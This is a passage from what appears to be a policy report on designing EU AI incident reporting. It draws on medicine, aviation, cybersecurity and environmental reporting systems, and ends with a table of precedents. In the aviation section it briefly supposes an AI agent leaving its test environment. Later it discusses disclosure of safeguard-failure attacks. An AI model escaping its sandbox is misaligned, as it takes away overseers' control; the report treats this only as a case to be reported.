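| How fast | 15 days if serious, 90 days if not | 72 hours, with a first analysis within 30 days and a final one within three months | Warning in 24 hours, notice in 72 hours, final report in a month |
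| Who sees the report | Regulators see the most; companies, researchers and the public see less | Mainly European aviation authorities | The national response team or authority, and other countries if the incident affects them |
| Volume | 1,765,581 reports in 2025 | 291,458 reports in 2019 | No comparable European total |
| Known weakness | Duplicate reports | Little feedback to the people who report | Victims may not notice an attack or may keep quiet about it |

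#### Side effects of medicines

The EU's medicines database, EudraVigilance, comes closest to solving the problem of foreign developers. In 2025 it received 1,123,683 reports from outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), 64% of the total. A company that sells a medicine in Europe must also report serious side effects that occur elsewhere in the world. If the AI Act had a similar rule, a company that offered its model in Europe would have to tell the AI Office about serious harm the model caused in Australia. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which runs the database, also passes reports on to the World Health Organization (658,743 in 2025), whereas the AI Office has no such partner.

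Duplicates in the database also create a lot of work. The 2025 reports covered only about 1.13 million individual cases, partly because companies send updates as they learn more. The same patient can also appear twice if a doctor reports to the company and the patient reports to the authority. In 2025 the agency assessed 202,820 pairs of suspected duplicates and created 106,666 combined reports from duplicates. AI reports will be far fewer at first, but the hiring example had five reports of three incidents, so the proportion of duplicates could be high.

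Medicine regulators can also partly make up for not knowing how many people took a drug, as is often the case, by comparing the share of reports that concern a particular side effect across drugs. Suppose 30 of the AI Office's 200 reports about products built on one model (15%) concerned discrimination, compared with 250 of its 5,000 reports about products built on other models (5%). Discrimination would be three times as common among the first model's reports, which would give the Office a reason to investigate even if it didn't know how many people used either group of products.

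This method helps identify what to investigate, but it does not measure risk. A newspaper story about one model's bias could prompt many similar complaints and raise the ratio. A model that causes a lot of every kind of harm might also look normal, because its mix of reports would match that of other models.

EMA therefore has people examine the results. In 2025 its staff reviewed 1,201 possible warning signs from the database, the scientific literature and other regulators, and sent 33 to the EU's drug safety committee. National authorities sent another 27. By the end of the year, 26 of the 60 had led to new information for doctors and patients. Another, about older people who needed hospital treatment after a chikungunya vaccine, led to a formal EU review.

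Companies were much less useful at spotting patterns in the shared data. From February 2018 to December 2025, a trial scheme required some of them to monitor the database for problems with their own products. They sent 61 separate notifications, of which 13 were valid and one led to a full assessment. The EU has ended the scheme. Companies may have reported other problems in other ways, but the result suggests that AI regulators should search the incident data themselves.

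The medicines system also depends on knowing exactly which product caused the harm. Drug companies have made more than 1.4 million entries in its product dictionary, which lists each medicine's name, ingredients, strength and authorisation. This dictionary is the best model for the list of AI model versions that the AI Office would need.

#### Aviation occurrences

Aviation law covers near misses that the AI Act's definition leaves out. An "occurrence" includes any safety-related event that could endanger an aircraft or a person if not corrected. *Introduction to Occurrence Reporting* (Poralla, 2026) lists the people who must report, including pilots, aircraft designers, maintenance staff and the workers who refuel and de-ice planes. The law puts the duty on individuals, so a company cannot keep an event from the regulator just by deciding not to report it.

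A worker at Lisbon airport who sees a baggage vehicle scrape a plane has 72 hours to tell the employer, which then has 72 hours to tell the Portuguese authority. Portugal records the event in its national database and sends it to a European repository within 30 days. An equivalent rule for AI would require an engineer who sees an agent leave its test environment to report it, even if the agent did no damage.

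Reported aviation occurrences rose from just over 200,000 in 2015 to 291,458 in 2019. The Commission's consultants used air traffic and other figures to forecast how many there would have been without the new law, and the actual number was higher. They could not show with certainty that the extra reports made flying safer, but the reports make it easier to find problems before a crash.

Aviation can also calculate accident rates, because it counts flights. Airlines worldwide had 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million, according to AviationPros' *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks*. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, reports more than 7.7 million flights in Europe in 2024 in its *Annual Safety Review 2025* (2025). A flight has a clear beginning and end, and airports record it, while an AI conversation may leave a record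 only with the company that provides the AI.

Eionet's members would recognize the system's weaknesses. At a workshop for the Commission's evaluation, 23 of 25 industry representatives said it was unclear what authorities did with their reports. National officials spent so much time collecting and processing reports that they had little left for analysis. Some countries uploaded reports that concerned another country without telling it. The same could happen under the AI Act if the AI Office passes a report of harm in Spain to the Irish authority.

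Protection for people who report has also lagged behind the law. Each country had to name a body to uphold the rules against punishing honest mistakes, but the Commission found that 11 had not done so and opened infringement cases. In small organisations, readers can often work out from the circumstances who was involved. The same would be true of the few companies that build the most powerful AI models.

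EASA looks for patterns across the reports. According to Poralla, an issue enters the agency's European risk process only if it could affect safety across the EU's aviation system and involves, for example, more than one type of product, organisation or country. A similar test for AI would admit a fault in a general-purpose model that appeared in both a hiring program and a credit program, but not a badly configured program in one office.

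#### Computer security incidents

Computer security offers the best precedent for sharing urgent warnings and dangerous details. Each EU country has at least one computer security incident response team, and the teams exchange information through a European network. A team that receives a report can also help the victim stop the attack, so a hospital under attack has a practical reason to call quickly. Few AI reporting rules provide such a reason.

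The network does not produce a figure comparable to the medicine and aviation totals. Under NIS2, countries send ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, anonymised summaries every three months, while the individual reports stay with the national bodies. This protects victims but makes it harder for researchers to find links between incidents.

Standards and other voluntary measures did not work well enough in the United States. Dixon and Frase describe how the government moved away from them and made reporting compulsory in selected areas. Europe has compulsory rules, but in May 2025, seven months after the deadline for writing NIS2 into national law, the Commission formally warned 19 countries that they had not fully done so.

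Security researchers who find a flaw that attackers could exploit normally tell the software maker privately, give it time to prepare a fix, and then publish the details. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 built on this long-standing practice. From September 2026, it requires makers of digital products to report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using it. In exceptional cases, the national team that receives the report can delay sending it to other countries if the details are too sensitive.

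The AI Office could handle reports of safeguard failures in much the same way. It could tell other model companies privately what kind of attack to test for, and publish the number of people affected straight away. But while a software company can often fix a vulnerability with a small update, an AI company may need to retrain its model and still not block every version of the attack. If a company has let people download a model, it cannot update their copies. Regulators would have to decide how long to keep an attack method secret when no complete fix is coming.

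### The closest precedent for each part

An AI reporting system would have to borrow from several fields at once. The table gives the closest precedent for each part.

| Part of the system | Closest precedent | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Defining what to report | Aviation | The law lists events for each kind of work and includes those that only could have caused harm |
| First warning | Computer security | A short notice goes out within 24 hours and the details follow |
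| Full account of one incident | Seveso accident database | Reports explain the causes for others to learn from, though they take far too long |
| Identifying the product | Medicines | Companies enter each product in a shared dictionary |
| Sending data from countries to the centre | Eionet | The same national administrations already use common formats, automatic checks and recorded versions |
| Linking reports of the same event | Medicines | Staff assess suspected duplicates and combine them |
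| Measuring total use | Aviation | Flights are a clear unit, which AI still lacks |
| Finding patterns | Medicines | Regulators can compare the mix of reports without knowing total use |
| Protecting people who report | Aviation | The law covers honest mistakes, although some countries were slow to apply it |
| Keeping dangerous details back | Computer security | Makers get time to fix a flaw before others learn how to use it |
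| Public record of each company | Factory emissions register | Anyone can look up a named site and, where it has one, its parent company |
| Checking what companies report | Factory inspections and air measurements | Authorities have evidence that the company does not control |
| Reports from outside the EU | Medicines | Selling in Europe brings a duty to report harm elsewhere |
| Comparing test results | Air quality laboratories and river grades | Laboratories measure the same gas, and countries align their grades without giving up their own methods |
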